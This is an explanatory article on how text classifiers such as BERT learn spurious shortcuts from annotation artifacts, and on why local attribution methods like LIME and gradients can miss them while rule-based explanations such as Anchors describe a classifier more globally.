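# Finding spurious features in text classifiers with rule-based explanations

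## Spurious features and how a text classifier learns them

A text classifier assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic for a forum comment. A feature is any checkable property of the input, such as the presence of a word, the length of a sentence or the overlap between two sentences. A spurious feature is correlated with a label in the training data but is not a sound reason for that label. If the trained model uses such a feature in place of the reasoning the task requires, the feature is called a shortcut. A model that relies on shortcuts can still score well on its test set. Rule-based explanations are one way to find shortcuts. Each rule has the form "when this pattern is present, the model predicts this label", and a person can read it and judge whether the pattern is a good reason for the label.

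Shortcuts come out of the ordinary way of training a classifier. Developers start with texts that people have labelled. For each text x the model f, with adjustable weights θ, gives a probability to every label, and a loss function ℓ turns the distance between those probabilities and the correct label y into a number. An optimiser then changes the weights step by step to make the average loss over the N training examples as small as it can:

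minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The formula has no term for the reason behind a prediction, so any pattern that predicts the label lowers the loss. If a crude pattern is right most of the time, little loss remains to push the model towards anything harder. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) attribute shortcuts partly to this kind of training, which settles on whatever reliably separates the labels in the given dataset. Pretraining does not remove the problem. BERT, the language model used in many experiments on shortcuts, first learns from a large amount of unlabelled text, partly by filling in masked words. Developers then fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on labelled examples with a loss like the one above.

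### Annotators' habits in language inference data

The best-known case comes from natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two large datasets, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018, also called MNLI). For each premise, a worker wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true.

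People who write hundreds of such sentences fall into habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. For the contradiction, the worker wrote that she is *not* taking money for her sticks. For the neutral sentence, the worker added a purpose, that she sells them to provide for her family. For the entailed sentence, the worker described the people more vaguely, as "at least three people". Across the data, words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" became strong signs of contradiction. "Cat" did too, probably because many of the photographs behind SNLI show dogs.

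To measure how well these habits predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It could not make the intended inference without the premise, but it still correctly labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set and 53.9% of the MultiNLI test set drawn from the same genres as the training data. Always guessing the most frequent label would have scored about 35%.

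Word overlap is a second artifact of the same process. Workers seem to have produced many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models had learned the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. A model using this rule will correctly predict that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it will wrongly predict that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails it too. In the MNLI training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 cases that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. More than half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could account for them with a second crude rule about negation.

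Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), consists of sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the right answer varies. It tests for the overlap assumption and two narrower versions: that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words ("The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced"), and that it entails any complete clause inside it ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept"). Each of its thirty templates supplies 1,000 examples. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI. The models were almost always correct when the right answer was entailment, but when it was not, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT did somewhat better than the others on some constructions, with 39% on one type of sentence with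 "and", but it got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, but they erred about equally often on both answers, so difficulty alone does not explain the models' one-sided errors. BERT's design does not explain them either. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8% of its original size, BERT did very well on HANS and its accuracy on MNLI barely changed (84.4% against 84.1%). It is less clear how far what BERT learned was general. When the researchers left entailed passive sentences out of the added data, BERT's accuracy on them fell to 0%, probably because the remaining non-entailed passives had trained it to reject every passive premise.

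Low accuracy on HANS reflects both use of the overlap shortcut and unfamiliarity with the grammar, because the HANS pairs require constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) reports results for a stronger model, RoBERTa-large, which scored 56.2% on non-entailed pairs from HANS and 93.6% on MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise.

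### Why held-out accuracy stays high

Developers usually split one collection of labelled texts at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets therefore come from the same workers with the same writing habits, so a shortcut learned from the training set also works on the test set. Gururangan and colleagues showed how this inflates scores by dividing the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and "hard" examples, which were the rest. The best of the three inference models they tried scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones.

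Learning a spurious feature is different from overfitting in the usual sense. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its individual training examples, so its accuracy drops on new examples from the same source, which held-out data is meant to reveal. In the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues, a shortcut works on such held-out data and fails only on out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs from a different source or mixture. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed, because it had learned position and ignored shape.

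Collecting more data in the same way does not help either, as Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) show in *Competency Problems* with a simple model of biased collection. Suppose that a word appears equally often with each of two labels in unbiased text, and that the collector, with probability r, discards any text that has both the word and the "wrong" label. Whatever the size of the resulting dataset, the word appears with the favoured label in 1/(2 − r) of cases, which is half when r is 0 and two thirds when r is 0.5.

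*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024), however, uses the word "overfitting" more broadly. Its hypothetical example is a sentiment model trained on data in which every book review is positive and every film review is negative, so the model labels "this book is badly written" as positive. The model's accuracy would not drop on held-out reviews from the same collection.

### Association and reliance

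The word counts above measure association, which is a property of the data. A feature a is associated with a label y when P(y | a) differs from P(y), and this can be computed from the dataset without a model. A trained model relies on a feature if changing the feature changes the prediction. Models trained on data with the same association can rely on it to different degrees. BERT-base and RoBERTa-large were both trained on MNLI, where overlap is associated with entailment, yet in the tests by Joshi and colleagues BERT-base scored 12.9% on the non-entailed HANS pairs, far below RoBERTa-large. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found in *UNMASK* that a pattern of absolute words went unused even though it multiplies the odds of contradiction in MNLI by ten.

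Gardner and colleagues tried to measure reliance by giving ALBERT-base, a relative of BERT, single words with no context. For each label in SNLI, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it statistically and the 50 most weakly associated. The model's average predicted probability of the label was higher for the strongly associated words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Real inputs are never one word long, as they acknowledge, so context might override this tendency.

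More direct tests alter a full text. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the label and checks that the prediction does not change. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should flip the true label and checks that the prediction changes too. Before running either test, someone has to decide which features should matter, and definitions of "spurious" differ on this.

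### Competing definitions of "spurious"

Take two features: the word "not", and a film's title in a review of that film, say *Titanic*.

Gardner and colleagues have the strictest view. In a task that requires understanding language, they argue, meaning comes from the way words combine, so no single word should carry any information about the label. Formally, p(y | xᵢ) should be uniform for every single feature xᵢ; they call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. Any departure from uniformity is an artifact, and they look for departures with a standard test statistic:

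z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label, p₀ is the share expected without bias, and n is the number of occurrences. The test flags frequent words for even a slight imbalance between labels. With two labels and a threshold of z = 5, a word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact if at least 75% of its occurrences share a label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%. In SNLI, the test flags common words such as "for" and "to".

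Under this definition, "not" and *Titanic* are both spurious if they correlate with a label, and so is "amazing" in a film review, even though reviewers mostly use it as praise. Gardner and colleagues grant that the word helps a system meant only to classify reviews accurately. But they care about whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment, including in sarcastic or negated sentences, and the correlation interferes with that goal.

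Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this conflates two properties. A feature is informative if knowing it alone helps to predict the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing that feature in a given text would not change the true label. Whether one property holds does not determine whether the other does. In his toy example of restaurant reviews, people tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so "pizza" is informative about sentiment, although replacing it with "sushi" in any one sentence doesn't change the sentiment. For the reverse case, suppose that positive reviews are split evenly between "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing", and negative ones between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". Neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment by itself, yet changing either one flips it. Such perfect balance would almost never occur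 in real text, so nearly every word fails the uniformity test.

For Eisenstein, a correlation is worth removing when the feature is informative but the label is invariant to it. A film's title fits this description well, like his own example of a film's actors. "Not" does not fit, because removing it changes the meaning of the sentence. His criteria also don't distinguish "not" from "delicious", since both are informative in ordinary data and the label depends on both. Treating only negation as suspect therefore requires a further argument from knowledge of the task. Such an argument exists for language inference, where *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* reports that negation is associated with contradiction in the crowdsourced training data but not in text that people produced under more natural conditions.

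Joshi and colleagues distinguish features more finely, using two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is how likely the label would be to change if the feature were different, among texts that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is how likely the label would be to appear if the feature were added, among texts that have neither. They define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. *Titanic* scores about zero on both, because replacing it with another film's name leaves a review as positive or negative as before (except in a sentence like "on a similar level as Titanic"). Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant. "Not" and word overlap both score high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Without "not", for example, "The differential will not grow" no longer contradicts a premise about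 the differential compounding over time, but adding "not" somewhere in a text does not reliably produce a contradiction.

The difference affects how a model can be tested. Swapping titles is a fair test because a good model should ignore the title, but it should use negation, so a prediction that changes when "not" is removed isn't evidence of a flaw. When Joshi and colleagues erased information about word overlap from the internal representations of RoBERTa-large, accuracy fell sharply on the examples they tracked, which were sentence pairs with high overlap but no entailment. Erasing information about a planted "!!", an irrelevant feature, did little harm. They admit that context can modify almost any feature, so their definition, read strictly, makes everything in language somewhat spurious. Measuring the two probabilities also requires people to relabel altered texts.

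Their sorting is still the most useful of the three for judging rules, because it shows that a rule can be unsound even when its word is relevant. "*Titanic* → positive" is a bad rule because the title is irrelevant. Every competent reader uses the word "not", but "'not' → contradiction" is still a bad rule because it leaves out the rest of the sentence. Rules of this second kind are more open to dispute, and human raters do not always agree on which rules are spurious.

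### Local, global, post-hoc and built-in explanations

A local explanation of a classifier covers one prediction. For example, it might give each word of a review an attribution score for how much the word contributed to the label "positive". A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many inputs. One example is a rule that applies to every input containing a given pattern.

Explanation methods also differ in where the explanation comes from. A post-hoc method examines a model after training and leaves it unchanged. Other models have explanations built in. In one common design, the model first selects a few words of the input and then predicts the label from those words, which also serve as the explanation. Attribution scores are usually local and post-hoc, while selected words are usually local and built-in. Older classifiers that rely on frequent phrases can be inspected as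 a whole, but Zhang and colleagues note that they either perform worse than modern neural models or do not apply widely enough. The rules that DISCO extracts are global and post-hoc, so a person can use them to look for shortcuts in a neural classifier that someone else has already trained.

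## Why explaining one prediction at a time can miss the cause

Attribution scores, the usual form of local explanation, have exposed shortcuts. But scoring each word leaves out how words jointly affect the prediction, and reading a few explanations reveals little about how the classifier handles other inputs.

### How LIME and gradient methods score words

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It works with any classifier, because it only needs to submit texts and read off the predictions. To explain the prediction for a text x, it takes these steps:

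1. It represents x as a list of its words. Any shortened copy of x then becomes a row of ones and zeros, z′, with a 1 for each word that is still there.
2. It makes many shortened copies, picking at random how many words to keep and which ones.
3. It runs the classifier on each copy z and records f(z), the probability of the label in question.
4. It gives each copy a weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Copies that lost only a few words therefore count most.
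5. It fits a linear model g to the recorded probabilities. The coefficients of g are the attribution scores.

The objective is:

minimise over g: Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum measures how badly the linear model reproduces the classifier near x. The term Ω(g) limits the explanation to at most K words, because it is infinite if g uses more than K and zero otherwise. In practice, LIME first picks K words with lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then computes their scores by least squares.

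Explaining one prediction at a time can work very well. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It got 94% of held-out posts right. When they explained one of its predictions, the words with high scores included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

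Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. A neural classifier turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector xᵢ. The gradient of the model's output f with respect to xᵢ describes how fast the output changes as that vector moves slightly. It has one component for every dimension of the vector, so a method must still reduce it to a single score. Three common ways are:

- gradient norm: ‖∇ᵢ f(x)‖
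- gradient times input: ∇ᵢ f(x) · xᵢ
- integrated gradients: (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b)) · (xᵢ − bᵢ)

The gradient norm is never negative, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a word but not whether the word raises or lowers it. The other two measures have a sign, which gives that direction. A gradient can be close to zero when the model is already certain. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradients over m steps from a baseline b, which represents an empty input, to the real text.

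### Two different classifiers with the same scores

Recall the hypothetical sentiment model that has seen only positive book reviews. Suppose that it has come to predict "positive" from the words "this" and "book", and compare two versions of it. One fires only if both words are present. The other fires if either is. Deleting words from "this book" gives four copies, with these outputs:

| Words left | "Both" classifier | "Either" classifier |
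|---|---|---|
| this, book | 1 | 1 |
| this | 0 | 1 |
| book | 0 | 1 |
| none | 0 | 0 |

If we fit a linear model with an intercept to all four copies, weighted equally, the coefficient of "this" is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For the "both" classifier, that is (1 + 0)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5. For the "either" classifier, it is (1 + 1)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Each classifier treats the two words the same way, so "book" also gets 0.5 in both models. The fit errors don't distinguish the classifiers either, because each linear model is off by 0.25 on every copy. Only the intercepts differ (−0.25 for "both" and 0.25 for "either"), and an intercept does not belong to any word.

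The exact tie depends on these settings. Ribeiro and colleagues write their linear model without an intercept, which gives each word a score of 1/3 for "both" and 2/3 for "either". Giving nearby copies more weight also separates the two classifiers' scores. But a person inspecting a model sees only one set of scores, with nothing to compare it to, and 1/3 for each word would equally fit a classifier that adds a third to the probability for each of the words present. SHAP, a related method, produces the tie without special settings. It takes the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty text and divides it among the words, treating interchangeable words alike, so each word gets 0.5 whether the classifier is "both" or "either".

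The difference determines which other texts the shortcut affects. The "either" classifier will call every review that contains "this" positive, while the "both" classifier requires both words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may be unfaithful if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest estimating the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. In the example, this estimate would warn the user that the explanation is incomplete, but it wouldn't show which rule the classifier follows.

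### Generalising from a few explanations

People usually read an explanation of one prediction to learn how the model behaves in general. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) measured how wrong such generalizations can be. It used SHAP to explain RoBERTa, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. In one positive sentence, "memorable" had the highest score, 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1, and "for" had −0.02. Scores from one sentence can't establish that the model generally gives very positive words a lot of weight and ignores function words, though a reader might easily conclude this.

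Zhou and colleagues wrote that conclusion as a rule they could check. In ExSum, a rule pairs a kind of word with the range in which the attribution scores of such words should fall. Their rule was that any word more positive than "memorable" in the dataset's sentiment ratings, such as "flawless" or "charming", scores at least 0.48. The rule covered 1.6% of the words in the data and held for only 3.1% of those. To make it hold for 90%, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1.

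The threshold was demanding, since only 0.2% of all words score that high. A weaker claim is much more accurate, as Zhou and colleagues found that about 92% of strongly positive words scored at least 0.01. A reader of the first explanation would have been right about the direction of the effect but badly wrong about its size. The belief about function words was also shaky, because only 64% of stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") scored between −0.05 and 0.05. Their scores tended to be positive, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the way SHAP masks words. Masking a stop word leaves an ungrammatical sentence, which the model rates as more negative, so the word's score partly reflects the damage done by masking.

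Reading more explanations helps, but slowly. Zhou and colleagues simulated inspectors who looked at 1, 10 or 30 explanations and derived rules from them in several ways. With ten explanations, only one procedure gave a rule that held more than 80% of the time, and that rule was for stop words. Choosing varied examples with a procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues had designed for this purpose generally gave less reliable rules than choosing at random, because it under-represented common words. Zhou and colleagues then spent about three hours writing nine rules from 300 sentences. These rules covered every word and held for 89.4% of the words in new sentences, but their score ranges were so wide that a randomly drawn score would have fallen inside them about 75% of the time.

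An inspector with a perfectly faithful explanation method can still miss a shortcut if none of the explained texts contain the cue. If a cue occurs in 22% of texts, as "Posting" did, the probability that at least one of ten random texts contains it is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%. For a phrase that occurs in 1% of texts, the probability is just under 10%, and with thirty texts it is still only 26%.

### Methods that disagree

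No available explanation method is perfectly faithful, and different methods can contradict each other. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four explanations of a single sentiment prediction by BERT. The gradient norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a score in between. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with a label could not tell whether this example supported the suspicion.

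Some of the disagreement comes from preferences built into the methods. To isolate these preferences, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on data that contained no pattern to learn. One dataset consisted of random sequences of 20 full stops and commas with random labels. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent relative, on such data ten times each, and the models performed at chance. Then they recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first. No position carried information about the label, so the top-ranked tokens should have been spread evenly over all 20 positions.

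Kamp and colleagues found that the explanations did not spread importance evenly across tokens. They measured the departure from an even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 (no departure) to 1. On the full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the first token. Integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16, and LIME 0.23 and 0.07. On sequences of distinct punctuation marks, the plain gradient also had the strongest preference for particular marks. Using the newer model, ModernBERT, did not solve the problem. On average, its explanations depended less on position than BERT's in two of the three artificial datasets, but more on the identity of the token in all three.

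The six methods gave different results for the same models, so this preference for certain positions can't come entirely from the network. Some of it could, because even a model trained on noise computes its output from something. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose preferred positions differed most from those of the other methods was also the one furthest from an even spread. Kamp and colleagues cautiously take this as a sign that an outlying explanation is more likely to be unreliable. But methods that work in similar ways can share a fault, so agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Two standard checks of faithfulness compare the model's output on the full text with its output on the top-ranked token alone, or on the text without that token. Both gave values near zero for all the methods, so they did not single out the plain gradient.

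Kamp and colleagues then moved to a task with real cues, detecting whether a text describes a causal relation. Each input consisted of three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, which were presented in all six orders. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). The preferences were mostly smaller than before, but BERT's explanations still leaned towards the last sentence, especially for non-causal texts. Those texts have no causal markers, and the methods highlighted more function words and punctuation instead. Someone looking for shortcuts could easily mistake these highlighted tokens for evidence of one.

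### Tests with planted shortcuts

To find out which method to believe, researchers need a model whose reasons they already know. One way to get it is a planted shortcut, an artificial pattern that they add to the training data. Bastings and colleagues took three datasets: short sentences from film reviews, the much longer IMDB film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied randomly chosen examples, inserted artificial tokens into the copies, and set the labels to match the tokens. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. They tried three kinds of shortcut:

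- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a second token is also in the text.
- Two tokens determine the label by the order in which they appear.

For the second and third kinds, they also added one of the tokens by itself to some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that this token alone would not predict the label.

They then checked that the models relied on the shortcut. On a test set in which the planted tokens determined every label, every model trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets dropped by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a developer looking only at those would have missed the shortcut.

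A method's precision in this test is the share of planted tokens among its top-ranked tokens, counting one token for the first kind of shortcut and two for the others. These are the results on IMDB for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads the text in sequence:

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
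| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME (3,000 copies) | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The gradient norm, which other researchers had dismissed because it has no sign, was the best method for BERT. Its precision was 0.99 or higher in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. For the LSTM, when the shortcut was a pair of tokens, it typically found only one of them. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM but did badly on BERT. A method that finds the simplest shortcut perfectly may therefore fail on a slightly harder one or on another model.

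Configuration mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking their norm cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. With integrated gradients, precision for the single-token shortcut on IMDB was 0.99 with a baseline of mask tokens and 0.28 with a baseline of padding tokens. All these numbers come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance.

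The test is also easier than finding shortcuts in real data, because the planted tokens occur nowhere else and always determine the label. A method gets full marks just for ranking the right tokens highest. If a shortcut needs two tokens together, a perfect explanation highlights both, but it would also highlight both if either were enough. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that attribution scores don't reveal interactions between features. They chose shortcuts made of tokens partly because highlighting can display them, and they doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical pattern from a dozen highlighted words. The overlap shortcut in language inference would be even harder to recognise, because it depends on the relation between two sentences.

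### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for and computed explanations for texts that contained them. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model has neither advantage. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, but only with images, which were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They then tested each model by adding a signal to images that it had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as spurious if this moved more than 85% of those images into the chosen class, and as normal if it moved less than 10% for every signal and class.

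Heatmaps from four gradient methods highlighted the tag when the inspector knew about it and looked at images that contained it. The heatmaps were unreliable for the blurred background, even under the same conditions. They also gave false positives, because they tended to highlight a tag in an image even for normal models, which did not use it.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of spurious and normal models on images without the spurious signal, as an inspector who didn't know the signal would see them. If the two look alike, the inspector has no reason to suspect a problem. On the hand X-rays in the tag experiment, a standard index of visual similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. They conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown signal. By their own rule of thumb, however, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean only weak similarity,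 so for three of the methods the heatmaps of the two kinds of model did differ. It is still unclear whether a person could learn anything from the difference.

A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, suggests that people mostly can't use explanations to recognize a model that relies on a spurious signal. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had not been warned about possible spurious signals gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 if they saw only its predictions, and 3 if they also saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them a little warier but did not lead them to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only the group shown results from TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV tests how much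 a model depends on a concept that the user has named in advance.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple images of shapes, then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it. They tested the classifier on models it had not seen, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Given integrated gradients heatmaps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% of the time on the other. On the second dataset, it did almost as well with images that had no planted signal and came from an unaffected class, although a person would see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

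Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the similarity index. In a toy task with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure of how well a method finds a known signal, compared with 1.0 for ideal heatmaps. This is a good reason to distrust the similarity figures from the earlier experiments, but it doesn't affect the study with participants, which did not depend on the index. The reply also offers little practical help for now, because the classifier learned from many models that researchers already knew to be spurious or normal, with the same planted signal, and someone with one doubtful model has no such collection.

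It is unclear how much of this applies to text. A highlighted word is easier to read than a patch of an X-ray, so an inspector may notice an unsuspected phrase more easily than an unsuspected blur, if they happen to look at a text that contains it. Like the blur, features such as length or word overlap are harder to notice.

### Models that select their own evidence

If explanations computed after training are unreliable, one alternative is to train a generator that selects a few words, called the rationale, together with a predictor that receives only those words. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes rationales that are long or fragmented. The words the generator leaves out cannot have influenced the predictor, a guarantee that LIME and gradient methods don't offer.

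However, the generator reads the whole text, so its choice of words can carry information that the words themselves lack. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can create a spurious correlation in a dataset that had none. Suppose that full stops are equally common in positive and negative beer reviews, but the generator happens to select them more often from positive ones. Full stops are then correlated with the positive label among the selected snippets. The predictor learns this correlation, its accuracy improves, and joint training pushes the generator to select full stops from positive reviews even more often. In symbols, a pattern Z can be independent of the label Y in the data, so that P(Y | Z) = P(Y), while P(Y | Z, g) differs from P(Y) once a particular generator g has selected the text. In an example that Liu and colleagues say they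 hand-picked, the entire rationale for a correct positive prediction was a full stop.

One experiment removed accuracy from the generator's objective, so that it selected an arbitrary 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these snippets still reached about 95% accuracy on them. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same snippets, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor's accuracy did not carry over to validation data, so it had largely memorised quirks of its training snippets. On its own, this experiment shows that a predictor can find a pattern in almost anything, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the generator is trained for accuracy.

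Liu and colleagues' second test is more convincing. They trained an attacker to select, from each review, a snippet that would make the predictor give the opposite label. The attacker succeeded very often against the standard design. When they changed the training so that the predictor had to treat the attacker's snippets as uninformative, the success rate fell to around 50%, and the selected rationales came closer to those that human annotators had marked. For hotel reviews rated on service, the standard design classified 97.5% correctly, but its rationales matched the human ones with an F1 of only 33.5 out of 100. An accurate prediction from a short rationale therefore doesn't prove that the rationale is a good reason for the label. With the change, accuracy was 97.0% and the F1 rose to 47.1. These results come from small recurrent networks and a single random seed, though the change also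 improved the rationales of a BERT-based version on three sets of beer reviews.

The difficulty remains when the explanation is built into the model, and it does not come from computing the explanation after training. DISCO is also a post-hoc method, and Zhang and colleagues use LIME as a reference for evaluating it. In the example with "this" and "book", LIME's queries returned 1, 0, 0, 0 for one classifier and 1, 1, 1, 0 for the other, which was enough to tell them apart. The linear model lost this difference by reducing the four outputs to one score per word. A rule such as "'this' and 'book' together → positive" keeps the combination, and anyone can check it against every text in the dataset that contains both words.

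## Rules that describe a whole classifier

Researchers score a rule by checking it against a whole dataset, and they use several measures. Suppose that a sentiment classifier has learned to link books with praise, and that it labels these ten invented reviews as follows:

| No. | Review | True label | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | this book is wonderful | positive | positive |
| 2 | this book is badly written | negative | positive |
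| 3 | I loved this book | positive | positive |
| 4 | a dull book | negative | negative |
| 5 | the book beats the film | positive | positive |
| 6 | a lovely film | positive | positive |
| 7 | this film is too long | negative | negative |
| 8 | the plot makes no sense | negative | negative |
| 9 | weak acting | negative | negative |
| 10 | a film to forget | negative | negative |

The support of a rule is the number of texts that contain its pattern, and its coverage is the share that do. Its precision is the share of those texts that have the rule's label, which can mean either the predicted or the true label. Two rules for this classifier score as follows:

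| Rule | Support | Coverage | Precision, predicted label | Precision, true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "book" → positive | 5 | 50% | 4/5 = 80% | 3/5 = 60% |
| "this book" → positive | 3 | 30% | 3/3 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |

The longer pattern is more precise but covers fewer texts. Adding a condition can never increase coverage, since every review that contains "this book" also contains "book". Most search methods therefore add a condition only if it raises precision. A rule that quotes an entire review is perfectly precise but covers only one text. Precision is also less reliable when a rule covers few texts. If a classifier chose its labels by tossing a coin, a phrase that occurs in three texts would still have a precision of 100% for "positive" one time in eight. A program that tries thousands of phrases will find many like this by chance.

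A rule's precision against the true labels measures an association in the data, while its precision against the predicted labels describes the classifier. A gap between the two is a warning that the classifier may rely on the words in the rule. Here the classifier labels all three "this book" reviews positive, although the writer of review 2 disliked the book. This does not prove that the classifier relies on "this book", because "wonderful" and "loved" could explain the predictions for reviews 1 and 3, leaving only review 2 as evidence.

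Fidelity is the share of the classifier's predictions that a set of rules reproduces. Every text needs a label, so texts that no rule applies to get the default label "negative" here. The rule for "book" reproduces eight of the ten predictions and misses reviews 4 and 6. The rule for "this book" also reproduces eight, but misses reviews 5 and 6, so two different descriptions of a classifier can have the same fidelity. Adding the rule "'lovely' → positive" to the rule for "this book" raises fidelity to nine out of ten. Much of the score can come from the default, which alone would reproduce five of the predictions here.

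### Building rules from single predictions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who made LIME, published a rule-based alternative called Anchors in 2018. The input is a classifier and one text x, and the output is a small set of words A, the anchor, that almost fixes the prediction. The precision of an anchor is

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z contains A)

where z is a randomly altered copy of x in which the words of A stay in place. The search begins with no words. It tries adding each word of the text, estimates the precision of each candidate from a sample of altered copies, and keeps the best. It repeats this until the precision passes a threshold, such as 0.95, and prefers anchors with high coverage among those that pass.

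Anchors distinguish the two classifiers that LIME could give identical scores. For the text "this book", a classifier that requires both words has the anchor "this, book", because replacing either word changes its prediction. If either word is enough, the anchor contains only one of them, so the user doesn't learn that the other would also have been enough.

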